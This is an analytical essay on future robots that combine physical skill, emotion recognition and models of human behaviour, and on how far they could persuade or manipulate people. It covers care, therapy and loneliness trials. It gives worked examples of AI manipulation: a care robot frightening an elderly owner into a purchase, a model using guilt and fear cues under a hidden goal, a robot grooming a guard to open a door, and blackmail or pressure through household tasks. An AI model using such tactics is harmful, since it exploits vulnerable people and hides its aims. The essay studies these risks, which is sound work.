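# Robots that move well, read emotions and understand human psychology: projected effects and the risk of manipulation

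## What the three abilities are and how they would work together

The projected robot would combine three abilities that engineers have so far developed mostly separately: skilled physical movement; the reading of feelings from faces, voices and words; and a working model of how people think and choose. Such a robot might nurse, teach or keep someone company, but also sell, campaign or deceive. No machine had all three abilities at a high level by December 2026, so most of the evidence on how one would affect people comes from text chatbots and scripted robots. Those results may not apply to a robot that has all three.

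### Three abilities in one machine

Embodied AI refers to AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes them as combining the body of a factory arm, which has little capacity to reason or act on its own, with a chatbot, which has some of that capacity. A robot can also carry its sensors from the kitchen to the bedroom as it follows a person, and Perlo and colleagues warn that it could infer habits and preferences that no fixed microphone or camera could capture.

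*Emotion recognition* means inferring what a person feels from face, voice, words, posture or bodily signals. *Closing the Affective Loop* (Pang, Kennington and Kawahara, 2026) describes how a small robot called Misty II was made to do this. The software looks up each word the speaker says in a dictionary of more than 20,000 English words, which people have rated for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how agitated) and dominance (how much in control). A neural network also estimates valence and arousal from the camera's view of the face. The output is a series of numbers that changes over the course of a sentence. These numbers describe the person's expression, and the feeling behind it remains a guess. For example, the dictionary gives "lovely" a high valence score even when the speaker says it through gritted teeth.

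A *behaviour model* predicts what people in general, or one person, will choose or do. An early example is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate in private. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) attributes part of Cicero's success to how it predicted other players' intentions and fitted its messages to those predictions. Cicero came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people. An earlier agent had learned a version of the game without messages only by playing against itself. It did very badly alongside programs that had learned from human games, which showed that its model of ideal players was a poor model of people.

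Understanding people in general is also different from knowing a particular person. A robot can turn to face whoever is speaking without having any record of them. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) call this "adaptation" in *Responsible Personalisation*, and use "personalisation" only for robots that fit their behaviour to a particular user.

Each ability makes up for something the others lack. A behaviour model alone can be checked only against the person's final decision, but emotion recognition adds signs of whether its prediction is right after each sentence. Emotion recognition alone can detect a frown but not its cause, and the behaviour model can suggest possible causes, such as the price, a sore hip or the memory of a pushy salesman. The body gives both systems a better view of the person and lets the robot respond in more ways, such as coming closer, falling silent, nodding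 or fetching the tablets. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) counts gaze, gesture, facial expression and the pitch and speed of the voice as part of how a robot delivers a message, separate from the message's content.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes, feels or does through communication, whether or not the change is intended. Burtell and Woodside leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, although nobody at Google had meant it to convince him of that.

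*Manipulation* is influence that hides its aim or exploits a weakness instead of giving reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a harmful kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which the speaker is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine and reject. A doctor persuades a patient rationally by showing her a drug's trial results, including side effects, and leaving the choice to her. A man who makes his wife doubt her own judgement until she relies on his is manipulating her through gaslighting, which *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists among ordinary manipulative tactics.

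In one of the subtler, disputed cases, a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, because some evidence suggests that patients more often agree when they hear about survival. Both figures are true. Defenders of this sort of nudge point out that the surgeon has to choose one wording or the other, and neither is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man in a packed subway car who uses the unavoidable jostling to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The fact that some jostling was unavoidable hardly excuses him. The analogy rebuts this defense of the nudge but doesn't show that the surgeon manipulates anyone, and philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

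Simple tests for manipulation misclassify clear cases. If manipulation has to be covert, guilt trips and nagging don't count, since the target usually knows what is going on. Counting every appeal to feeling would include graphic warnings about smoking. The two-part definition above (a hidden aim or an exploited weakness) resembles one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow gave in 1978. It covers more cases but leaves open what the two halves have in common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that it is hard to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Machines raise a further question about intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that, without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people even though their designers never intended it.

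### The feedback loop

A system could combine these abilities in a *feedback loop*. It would act on a person, for example by asking a question, and then observe the reaction, such as the person's words, their tone or a glance at the door. It would use that reaction to update its estimate of the person's state and choose its next act. Rosenberg (2026) warns in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* that adaptive systems of this kind could become a dangerous form of targeted influence.

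Social media feeds already do a slower version of this, using clicks and viewing time to revise what they show. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a conversational system can change the response itself, whereas a feed only chooses among existing posts. Users may also tell a conversational system directly why a suggestion was unwelcome or what they are afraid of.

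The choice in the last step fits in one line:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,V(a,s)$$

The decision rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value for the goal, given the machine's current estimate of the person's state. Here $s$ is a state the person might be in, $P(s)$ is the probability the machine currently assigns to it, and $V(a,s)$ is how far act $a$ would advance the goal if the person were in that state. After the person shows a reaction $r$, the machine updates its estimate by Bayes' rule, $P(s \mid r) \propto P(r \mid s,a)\,P(s)$, which gives more weight to states in which that reaction was likely. The decision rule is an idealisation, and a system built on a language model may never calculate any of this explicitly. It is useful because it separates the estimate of the person, $P$, from the goal, $V$.

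### A care robot and a hesitant owner

Suppose a home care robot looks after an 82-year-old woman. The company that made it also sells a night-time monitoring plan for a monthly fee, and she is hesitating to buy it. The robot estimates a 60% chance that the price puts her off and a 40% chance that she is frightened at night and would rather not discuss it. It could do one of three things next. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, and health is scored from −10 to +10.

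| Next act | Chance she signs up, before her reaction | Chance she signs up, after her reaction | Expected value for her health, after her reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the cost and how to cancel | 22% | 17% | +0.3 |
| Describe a fall and a night on the floor | 19% | 28% | −3.0 |
| Ask about her nights and offer to tell her nurse | 12% | 13% | +3.7 |

At first, the robot's goal is sales. Going through the cost would win her over 30% of the time if price is the obstacle and 10% of the time if fear is. That gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22%, the best of the three options, so the robot goes through the cost. She nods at the price, but her voice tightens when the conversation turns to the night. That reaction is, say, three times as likely in a frightened person as in a thrifty one, so the robot raises its estimate of the chance that she is afraid to two in three. The story of the fall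 is now most likely to win her over, at 28%, so the robot tells it, although nobody instructed it to frighten her.

If the robot has the same camera, microphone and two-in-three estimate, but its goal is the owner's health instead of sales, the story of the fall ranks last and the question about her nights ranks first. Knowing that she is afraid at night makes it easier for the robot either to sell to her or to help her. Whoever sets $V$ decides which it does, and she may have no way of checking. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* points out that the user sees the conversation but may not see the stored profile or the objective that steers the conversation.

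A robot with a kind goal may still manipulate people, though. If the monitoring plan really does prevent injuries, and the designers count only injuries, the robot might again choose the frightening story, this time for her own good. Akbulut and colleagues would call that a process harm, because it undermines her ability to decide for herself, even if the outcome doesn't harm her. Rational persuasion, as they define it, requires being open about the goal and respecting the listener's autonomy. Those conditions limit which acts the robot may consider, whatever goal it uses to score them.

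A modest version of the loop already exists. The robot that Pang and colleagues built estimates the speaker's emotional state, passes the estimate to a language model that writes a reply of at most 15 words, picks a matching gesture, and carries its own emotional display over into the next turn. Five people each talked for five minutes with this system and for five minutes with one that used only their words. On a seven-point scale, they gave the fuller system an average rating of 5.10 and the words-only system 4.75, although they found the fuller system slightly less human-like. Five people are too few to establish much about the benefit. The design is more informative than the ratings, because the robot's purpose, emotional support, is set by a few lines of written instructions to the language model that a company could rewrite in a minute.

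A model with a hidden goal can also use manipulative cues without being told to. In part of their study, Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy and told it not to deceive anyone. Even so, 8.8% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear or false urgency. The share was 30.3% when the instructions asked for such cues. Across the study, however, the frequency of the cues did not reliably predict whether people changed their minds, so a machine that uses them often may still be ineffective at manipulating people.

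### Two routes to a changed mind

A frightening story or a friendly manner can persuade people to buy something without giving them a reason to. The best-known explanation in psychology is that messages persuade by two routes. On the central route people weigh the arguments, and on the peripheral route they rely on cues, such as whether the speaker is likeable or an authority. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested this on 145 University of Missouri students, who heard a recording that argued for a compulsory final-year exam. The arguments were either strong or weak, and were attributed to either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. The quality of the arguments mattered most when students believed the exam might be introduced in the next year, while the source mattered most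 when they believed it was ten years away and would not affect them. Chaiken (1980) found a similar split with likeability, which swayed only the less involved listeners.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, the fullest statement of the theory, adds that people need the ability to weigh arguments as well as the motive, and that opinions formed this way last longer. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue for one route instead of two, with a speaker's expertise treated as another piece of evidence. This is a fair point about cues, since trusting an expert is often sensible.

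The practical consequence for the care robot is much the same on either view. The plan affects the owner's money and her nights, so she has a strong motive to think it through. But she may lack the ability late in the evening, when she is tired and has a long contract in front of her. A robot that recognises tiredness could ask her then or wait until morning.

The loop is simple, but people disagree about how well its parts would work in a real home. Companies already sell some walking robots, but it is unclear how soon one could move safely around an 82-year-old, how well it could tell fear from thrift in her voice, or how well it could predict what she will do about either. Knowing her personally might make the robot far more persuasive, or good information might persuade anyone just as well. It is also uncertain whether the same words would persuade her more when they come from a body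 in the room than from a screen. A decision she makes may fade within months, unless a year of daily conversation keeps reinforcing it. Someone also has to set the robot's goal, whether that is the owner, her family, the manufacturer or a hacker.

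## Would such a machine influence people far more than a human can?

In the invented example, the care robot became 11 percentage points more likely to make its sale when it detected fear in its owner's voice and stopped talking about price. Nobody knows whether a real machine would gain a few points this way or come to control its owner's decisions. People debating this question often use the term *superhuman persuasion*, which means changing minds well beyond what the best human persuaders manage.

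Experiments have partly answered this question for typed conversation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-generated content changes beliefs in experiments at least as well as non-expert humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI is also more persuasive than experts, at least among strangers. The remaining dispute is about how much more persuasive a machine could become, and whether this skill matters much outside an experiment. Some expect influence unlike anything people have had to deal with before, while others expect a fairly low ceiling.

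### A thermostat for opinions

*The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes the clearest mechanism for the alarming view. It analyses the feedback loop using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal. With a thermostat, for example, the householder sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and a controller adds or cuts heat until the room reaches that temperature. When the system being controlled is a person, the goal is whatever a sponsor or government wants her to buy or believe. A camera and microphone track her reactions, and the machine chooses its next sentence to move her closer to that goal.

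An advertisement can't adjust to a person's reaction, because it has finished by the time the person reacts. Rosenberg compares today's social media influence campaigns to buckshot fired at broad groups, and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles.

Rosenberg acknowledges that human salespeople also adjust to their customers, but he argues that machines will perceive and remember more. He expects them to detect facial expressions too brief for a human to notice, along with changes in blood flow under the skin and in pupil size. Over many conversations, they would also learn whether a customer yields to facts, emotional appeals or attempts to exploit her insecurities. Machines can also plan. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash learned to bluff human players at the board game Stratego, sacrificing pieces to win later, though bluffing in a board game is very different from persuading someone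 to give up her savings. Memory seems the strongest of these arguments, since shop assistants don't keep notes on a single customer for ten years.

In VentureBeat's *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you*, Rosenberg adds that people will defer to a machine they believe is a superior mind, whether or not it is one, and that we will probably all be "outmatched". He was still as concerned in January 2026, when he argued in Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs are not Jobsian bicycles of the mind* that agents should not form closed loops around people to persuade them.

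The thermostat also shows what Rosenberg would have to prove. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees only because the boiler can outpace the heat that escapes through the walls. With a candle in a barn, the finest thermometer in the world makes no difference. Suppose one conversation can shift a person's opinion by at most $u$ points, and that she loses a fraction $\lambda$ of the accumulated shift before the next one, because she sleeps on it or talks to her sister. However long the conversations go on, the total shift can't exceed

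$$d_{\max} = \frac{u}{\lambda}$$

If $u$ is 2 points and she loses a tenth of the shift each time, the ceiling is 20 points. If she loses half, it is 4. Better sensors raise $u$ by helping the machine choose the right sentence, but they don't determine how far that sentence can move her. Someone who talks to the robot every day and to hardly anyone else will lose less of each shift, which also raises the ceiling. Rosenberg's argument establishes that such a machine would steer people, but not how far.

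### What a text test leaves out

A typed conversation leaves out most of the signals a machine could use, such as hesitation in the voice or a glance at the clock. A system built to be as persuasive as possible would take in live sound and video of the person's face, including her gaze, pupils and pulse. It would also need to interact with her for long enough to try different approaches and learn how she in particular responds. It would have an emotionally expressive voice and a face, and it could show her charts or footage, real or faked. If this is right, a text-only test gives something closer to a lower bound on a machine's persuasiveness than to an estimate of it. This could even support a practical rule of sticking to text now, because someone who gets used to talking machines gradually may not notice when they become dangerous.

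This argument is hard to refute, but it is also hard to base a prediction on. Each feature it says engineers could add might increase a machine's influence a great deal or hardly at all. Some might even reduce it, since a robot with a voice and a face could speak flatly or smile at the wrong moment, and these flaws wouldn't show in text.

Burtell and Woodside ask what limits human persuaders. People get tired, have reputations to protect, and give up early on difficult listeners, whereas a machine can continue for as long as the listener does. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see him only every few months, but a machine can raise the subject as often as works best and draw on what worked with all its other patients. It can also play a role, such as a therapist, and people may trust what it says in that role more than they should.

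Another advantage on their list is that a machine can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will work best. Suppose the effects of the possible replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the machine predicts those effects perfectly. The best of 100 drafts then beats the average draft by about 2.5 points, and the best of 1,000 beats it by about 3.2, so drafting ten times as many replies adds about 0.7 of a point. Choosing among drafts therefore helps a lot only if wording matters a lot, with a standard deviation nearer 10 points than 1, and the two camps disagree about whether it does.

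Burtell and Woodside also list disadvantages AI has in influencing people. The first is that it has no body, and so lacks the gestures and mannerisms people use to decide whom to trust, but the projected robot would have a body. Humans also often distrust new technology, though they sometimes trust machines more than each other. Finally, people tend to conform to those around them, and it was unclear in 2023 whether anyone would conform to a machine in private.

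Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said in an interview that machines will be smarter than us emotionally as well as intellectually, and so better at manipulating our emotions (reported in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*). He argues that language models learn manipulation by example, because they learn by predicting the next word in documents from all over the web, in which people constantly manipulate each other.

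By imitating people, a machine could become as persuasive as they are. It's less clear how imitation could make it much more persuasive, though a single model can combine the methods of preachers, salesmen and confidence tricksters, which few people could. Going further would probably take practice with feedback. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum essay, points out that persuasion suits this kind of training unusually well, because each attempt is short and thousands of results can be collected. It also puts the likely demand from digital advertisers at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, with tens of billions more from propaganda.

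### What people might use it for

The most ordinary use of such influence is selling. Burtell and Woodside imagine someone asking a virtual partner what to have for dinner and getting the name of a restaurant that pays for the mention. The care robot's monitoring plan is a more expensive example. Unlike a celebrity, who endorses a product to millions of people in the same words, a companion can tailor its endorsement to each person.

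A care robot could be used for fraud just by changing what it says. Someone who hijacked an elderly woman's robot would learn her grandson's name, that she worries about him, and that she is most confused around nine in the evening. A telephone fraudster has to guess all of this. The hijacker could have the robot tell her at that hour that her grandson has had an accident and needs money tonight.

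The most striking evidence is for extracting secrets. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute, claims that AI is already superhuman at this. The institute had 16,000 people play games of social deception in which they had an incentive to tell an AI nothing. Games have low stakes, and people guard a bank password more closely than a secret they were given ten minutes ago. A household robot, however, would overhear most of the information it needed and would have to ask only for the rest, such as which neighbour keeps the spare key.

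Burtell and Woodside also give a political example. A user watches a debate between two candidates, and his virtual partner asks what he thought of it. In the conversation that follows, the partner gently casts doubt on one candidate's competence, in terms tailored to the user. Campaigns now need volunteers to knock on doors. If machines with personal ties to millions of users did this instead, Burtell and Woodside think opinion could shift on a mass scale in a short time. Their larger fear is that if machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs might come to depend on the few who run the machines, or on the machines' own incentives.

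The last use can succeed with only one victim. Suppose a cleaning robot shares the night shift with a data centre guard. After six months of talking with him about his divorce, it asks him to prop a door open for a delivery. He would refuse a stranger, and he may well refuse the robot nine times in ten. But a machine that works in a hundred buildings needs only a few guards to agree, and its average success rate across all of them would make it look unpersuasive.

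### Why words might run out

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that persuasion has limits, however intelligent the persuader. He was confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not compose ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way."

His example is extreme, but it reflects a general limit. Words influence a person only through what she already wants, fears and believes, so intelligence can achieve only so much with them. A chess program far stronger than any human would probably still lose to a middling player if it started with half its pieces. Elsewhere in the interview, Caplan argued that even perfect advice on making biological weapons doesn't replace the necessary laboratory and materials. Persuasion also depends on more than intelligence. A daughter can get her father to give up driving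 partly because he knows how an accident would hurt her. A machine could make the same speech, word for word, but he wouldn't have that reason to agree.

But hardly any persuader needs to achieve so much in ten words. A company that sells a monitoring plan has thousands of conversations in which to sell it, and only needs a signature. Caplan also views longer exposure quite differently. Earlier in the same interview, he said it was very hard for a psychologically normal person to follow heavily biased television or newspaper coverage for a long time without picking up its slant. Even people who know about the bias tire of correcting for it. That sounds much closer to Rosenberg's worry than to the idea that persuasion has a low limit.

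In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS, gave a fuller theory of why people are hard to persuade. He argues from evolution that communication lasts only if it benefits both sides on average, because listeners who kept being harmed by it would evolve to stop listening. Some gazelles jump in front of wild dogs, which the dogs can treat as a reliable sign of fitness because a sick or injured gazelle couldn't do it. A foetus, by contrast, has no reliable way to signal to its mother how much food it needs. Each produces more and more hormones to counter the other, and the mother ends up providing about as much food as she would have otherwise.

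Humans accept far more information from one another than other apes do. A chimpanzee will usually ignore someone who points to help it find something. On Mercier's account, humans can safely be this open only because they check what they hear, weighing how plausible it is, how good the arguments are and who is speaking. He calls this *open vigilance*. It implies that when the checks stop working, people fall back on what they already think rather than become gullible, which people alarmed about such machines tend to overlook. In a world full of slick machine-made arguments, people would then change their minds less than before and reject good advice along with bad.

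One reply is that evolution prepared us for life in villages, not for machines that practise on millions of people. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared such machines to cheese-flavoured crisps, which food scientists design to get past an appetite that once served us well. Mercier answered that even overweight people typically miss their calorie target by only about 10%. But this seems to support Wiblin's comparison, because people become overweight through small errors in the same direction every day, and a household robot could manipulate people through similarly small, repeated errors.

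Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that the process that makes conversational AI useful may also give it characteristics that bypass human vigilance, even when nobody lies and nothing is inaccurate. This might happen with the care robot. Vigilant people look for a speaker with a poor record or something to gain. A robot that has been right about the tablets for a year shows no sign of either, although its manufacturer may have a great deal to gain.

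### Most messages never get a hearing

A second argument for the low ceiling is that attention is scarce, which would limit a message's influence even if minds were easy to change. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, point out that a message has no effect until someone pays attention to it. The 2024 election cycle in the United States cost more than $15 billion, and voters already had more messages than they could take in, so one more, from a machine or not, made little difference.

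Skeptics can also point to the weak record of mass persuasion. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later study, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Commercial advertising does slightly better. A 1% increase in spending typically raises sales by about 0.1%. Simon and Altay argue that people look for material that suits what they already believe, rely on a few sources they trust, and doubt true news more than they believe false news.

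Reach can matter more than skill, as an invented example shows. If a campaign sends a message to 10 million people, one in a thousand reads it, and it convinces 5% of those readers, the campaign gets 500 converts. Doubling the message's persuasiveness would raise that to 1,000, while getting one person in twenty to read the original version would raise it to 25,000. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose own results favour the machines, concede that across digital content, exposure varies far more than the persuasive power of each exposure.

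This argument seems right for election advertising, but it is much less reassuring about a home robot, which has its owner's attention throughout the day. People already choose to spend plenty of time with companion programs. Burtell and Woodside report that Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020, and that by the company's own count its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine between humans who text each other. The advertising studies also concern unsolicited, one-way messages. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions on a wide range of topics, but caution that the participants in those experiments were paid and might not have bothered otherwise.

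Sceptics can reply that an owner who listens to her robot about taking her tablets may not want to hear its views on tax policy, and can tell it to be quiet. Trust also depends on the source, and a source can lose it. In Simon and Altay's example, a poor-quality video that the BBC vouches for will have more impact than a high-quality one from an ordinary user. By the same reasoning, one newspaper story about care robots that frighten old women into buying subscriptions could undo years of accumulated trust, even in robots from honest manufacturers.

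The evidence for that sort of backlash is thin so far. Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers have not found that labelling AI-written messages makes them less persuasive. This doesn't refute Mercier, since a scandal might provoke distrust that a label doesn't. But anyone who expects distrust to protect people has to explain why labels have not yet made them harder to persuade.

### A small edge over many people

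Many researchers hold a position between the two camps. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that these systems persuade the way anyone does, by citing evidence and making a case. Stafford sees nothing superhuman in this. If language models disrupt anything, it will be because they can hold an unlimited number of conversations, and conversation persuades better than broadcasting.

Mercier comes close to agreeing. He grants that people change their minds after a real discussion with someone they have no reason to distrust, who can answer their objections and ask about their own experience. He mentions canvassers whose 20-minute doorstep conversations about transgender rights had a small but detectable effect. He also thinks that if machines add anything to persuasion, it will come from fitting the argument to the individual, because a philosopher who could talk to each of his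 readers would convince more of them than his book does. Mercier is reassured because he finds it hard to imagine such conversations at scale, since people have so little time. He was speaking before most of the current experiments, and said he didn't know much about language models. A machine that spends the whole day with its user removes much of that time constraint.

Machines that talk to millions of people could matter even if their effect on each person is slight. If they talked to 20 million voters and changed one vote in a hundred, they would change 200,000 votes, and national elections have been won by fewer. No voter would notice anything unusual, and most would correctly say that the machine had not changed their minds.

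Two things could limit the machines' total influence. First, rival parties would have their own machines, and equally persuasive ones might largely cancel out, as rival advertisers often do. This would help in elections but would not protect the owner of a care robot, who has no competing machine at home to argue the other side. Second, friends and relatives also have a lot of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. For example, a brief comment from the owner's nurse might still influence her more than a month of conversation with the robot.

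In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon says we are nowhere near a world in which AI talks the public into rethinking its votes, but he fears a slow loss of trust in institutions. That fits Mercier's theory well. Both expect people to stop believing things more readily than they start believing them, which can badly harm a society even without superhuman persuaders.

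### Bribes and threats

In much of the debate about superhuman persuasion, people confuse persuasion with bribery and blackmail. Persuasion changes what someone believes or feels about her options, whereas bribery and blackmail change the options themselves. A guard who opens a door for a million dollars, for example, may still think it should stay shut.

Caplan's remark about words doesn't apply to money. A credible offer of a million dollars works about equally well whoever makes it, so a clumsy talker with a bank account may get further than a brilliant one without. It would be odd to call this superhuman persuasion, but a forecast of harm should still include it, because the harm is the same whether people are persuaded or paid. A machine that can't talk people into things is therefore not necessarily safe.

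Emotion recognition and a behaviour model could also help the projected robot work out what bribe a guard would accept, or which secret could be used to blackmail him. A robot that lives with people would routinely come across such secrets. It could also use its physical tasks to apply pressure. A care robot that fetches its owner's supper and unlocks the front door could pressure her by doing either slowly. Some cases fall between coercion and manipulation. A companion robot that acts coldly whenever its owner mentions cancelling the subscription threatens her with a real loss and exploits her loneliness.

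These methods also have limits. Bribes cost money every time, so they are better suited to influencing one guard than 20 million voters. They also leave payments that an investigator can find, and a threat gives its victim a reason to call the police. An empty threat is a lie, and victims are vigilant against it as they are against any other lie.

### What each side expects to see

The two views become clearer when one asks what evidence would count against each. Both are compatible with a machine that beats experts in a typed debate, although that result already fits poorly with the version of the low ceiling that Mercier accepted in his interview, in which machines become not much more persuasive than the most persuasive people alive. Their forecasts differ more clearly on the following points.

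| What to watch | If influence can far exceed the human level | If the ceiling is low |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive text system gains a face, a voice and a camera | A large gain, which grows with acquaintance | A small gain, which soon levels off |
| Models become more capable | Their lead over the best humans keeps widening | Their lead stops growing |
| The claim is false, or bad for the listener | The machine still succeeds, if less often | Success drops sharply as people catch on |
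| The public learns that machines manipulate people | People remain easy to influence | People stop listening, even to good advice |
| One party has much better machines | Large and sudden swings in opinion | Party loyalty and personal circumstances still decide most votes |

On the middle view, the effects will be too small to see in any one person and will show up only in totals, such as sales figures or close elections. That makes this view harder to prove wrong than the other two.

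The table's row on false and harmful claims probably separates the camps best. If a machine persuades people to get a vaccine that is good for them, that shows that good arguments work, as Mercier has argued for years. A low ceiling on persuasion would be much harder to defend if a machine could regularly talk well-informed adults into bad purchases after someone had warned them, and keep doing it after they had seen the bills.

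## Would living with such a machine help people or make them dependent?

A home robot could change its owner's life without changing any of her opinions. She might sleep better with it in the house, or she might stop ringing her sister in the evenings. Limits on how persuasive robots can be would not prevent attachment, because people grow attached to machines that never try to persuade them. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020) cites research on adults who became attached to remote-controlled bomb disposal robots and to robot vacuum cleaners.

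### What the three abilities could do together

Suppose a man is learning to walk again after a stroke. A chatbot can encourage him but can't catch him if he falls. A strong robot without emotion recognition can catch him, but it can't distinguish tiredness from fear when he stops halfway down the corridor. The projected robot could keep a hand under his elbow, detect the fear in his voice and suggest walking only as far as the window. Its behaviour model would help it choose when to encourage him, for instance by predicting that he will try again after lunch if nobody pushes him now.

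Physical help is easy to underrate in a debate that is mostly about feelings. In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Sharkey and Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, retell a story from a British parliamentary report. A woman visiting her husband, a very private man, in hospital found him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry, since they would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that came when he called could have taken him to the toilet. Some frail people might even prefer a machine's help with toileting and bathing, perhaps mainly because nobody else would be in the room.

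Japanese engineers built Riba, a robot with a teddy bear's face that could carry a person from bed to wheelchair. A robot that lifts people without asking could make them feel like objects, and *Granny and the robots* warns that they might feel even less in control than they do with human nurses. Emotion recognition can partly remedy this, because a robot that detects a flinch can stop and ask.

In therapy, a robot might help mainly by keeping people in treatment. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour, is available online without a therapist, but people often drop out. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (2026) tested adding a social robot to such a programme. Participants stuck to it better and were more satisfied, but neither their loneliness nor their mood improved significantly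 over three sessions. Most had few mood problems to begin with, which left little to improve.

Teaching depends on similar judgements. A stuck pupil and a bored pupil may both stare out of the window, and a robot that could tell them apart could give the stuck pupil a hint and the bored one a harder problem. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that schools short of staff would trust a robot with decisions it can't make well because it seems to understand children. They also doubt that a robot minding children could tell a child who picks up scissors for a craft project from one who is about to poke them into a toaster. Current models would probably do better on that example than the robots of 2020, but a robot that seems understanding still encourages people to trust it before anyone has checked that it makes good decisions.

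### Motivating without manipulating

Most of these uses involve some persuasion. Vonschallen and colleagues propose a model to help designers build agents that "motivate rather than manipulate" their users. In it, an agent's knowledge shapes its behaviour, which in turn shapes the user's response. This knowledge covers the agent's own role and limits, the user, and the situation. Designers can't script everything a language model produces, but they can decide what information it receives. For example, a nursing home robot given information about the week's events might use it to encourage a resident to attend therapy, and one given instructions about its own limits might decline to give medical advice.

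Vonschallen and colleagues tested a simplified version of the model on 113 people, who chatted online with an agent built on GPT-4. In scenarios about fitness, nutrition and investment, participants divided up resources, talked with the agent and then divided them again. They moved further towards the agent's recommendation when it had information about them or about the topic. Giving it an extraverted, assertive personality made no significant difference. Without information about the topic, the agent sometimes made up its recommendations.

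The test involved no robot. In an earlier study, *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) tried a similar set-up with 12 people and Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper paused for about three seconds before each reply and couldn't interpret anything it saw, so it was far from able to notice distress.

The model is a sensible guide to what a care robot needs to know, but it doesn't distinguish motivation from manipulation. The experiment measured success by how far people moved towards the agent's advice, whether or not that was good for them. Vonschallen and colleagues suggest preventing manipulation by restricting what agents know about users and situations, but that would also limit how much the agents could help, as with the care robot and its owner's fear.

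### What the trials have measured

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial with people much like the hesitant owner of the care robot. The 73 participants were lonely, aged 65 or over, and lived alone in or near Tokyo. Those who finished had an average age of 82, and 94% were women. A computer randomly assigned about half of the participants to four weeks with a talking robot called BOCCO emo, and the others received nothing during that time. The robot reminded people about medicines and meals, set them quizzes and read out messages from their families.

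Loneliness scores, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group, a difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Well-being improved by 1.9 points more on a 25-point scale in the robot group than in the control group, but depression did not change significantly.

The benefit was modest. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which an earlier trial had found with Paro, a robotic seal. Human operators also wrote BOCCO emo's conversational replies, working in shifts around the clock, and participants said this made the conversations feel authentic. The result may reflect the value of a kind stranger who is always available more than the value of a robot. Murayama and Takase expect it to hold for automated robots, whose users describe similar experiences, but they didn't test this.

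Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, pooled 19 studies of 1,083 older people and found that loneliness fell by 0.59 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.3 in the Tokyo study. The pooled figure may be too high, because small studies with disappointing results seem to be missing from the published literature. Eleven of the studies had no control group, although the eight controlled studies reported larger effects on average.

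Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also found no significant difference between robotic pets, humanoids and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. That doesn't fit well with the idea that a machine needs a capable body to relieve loneliness. However, their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for one type.

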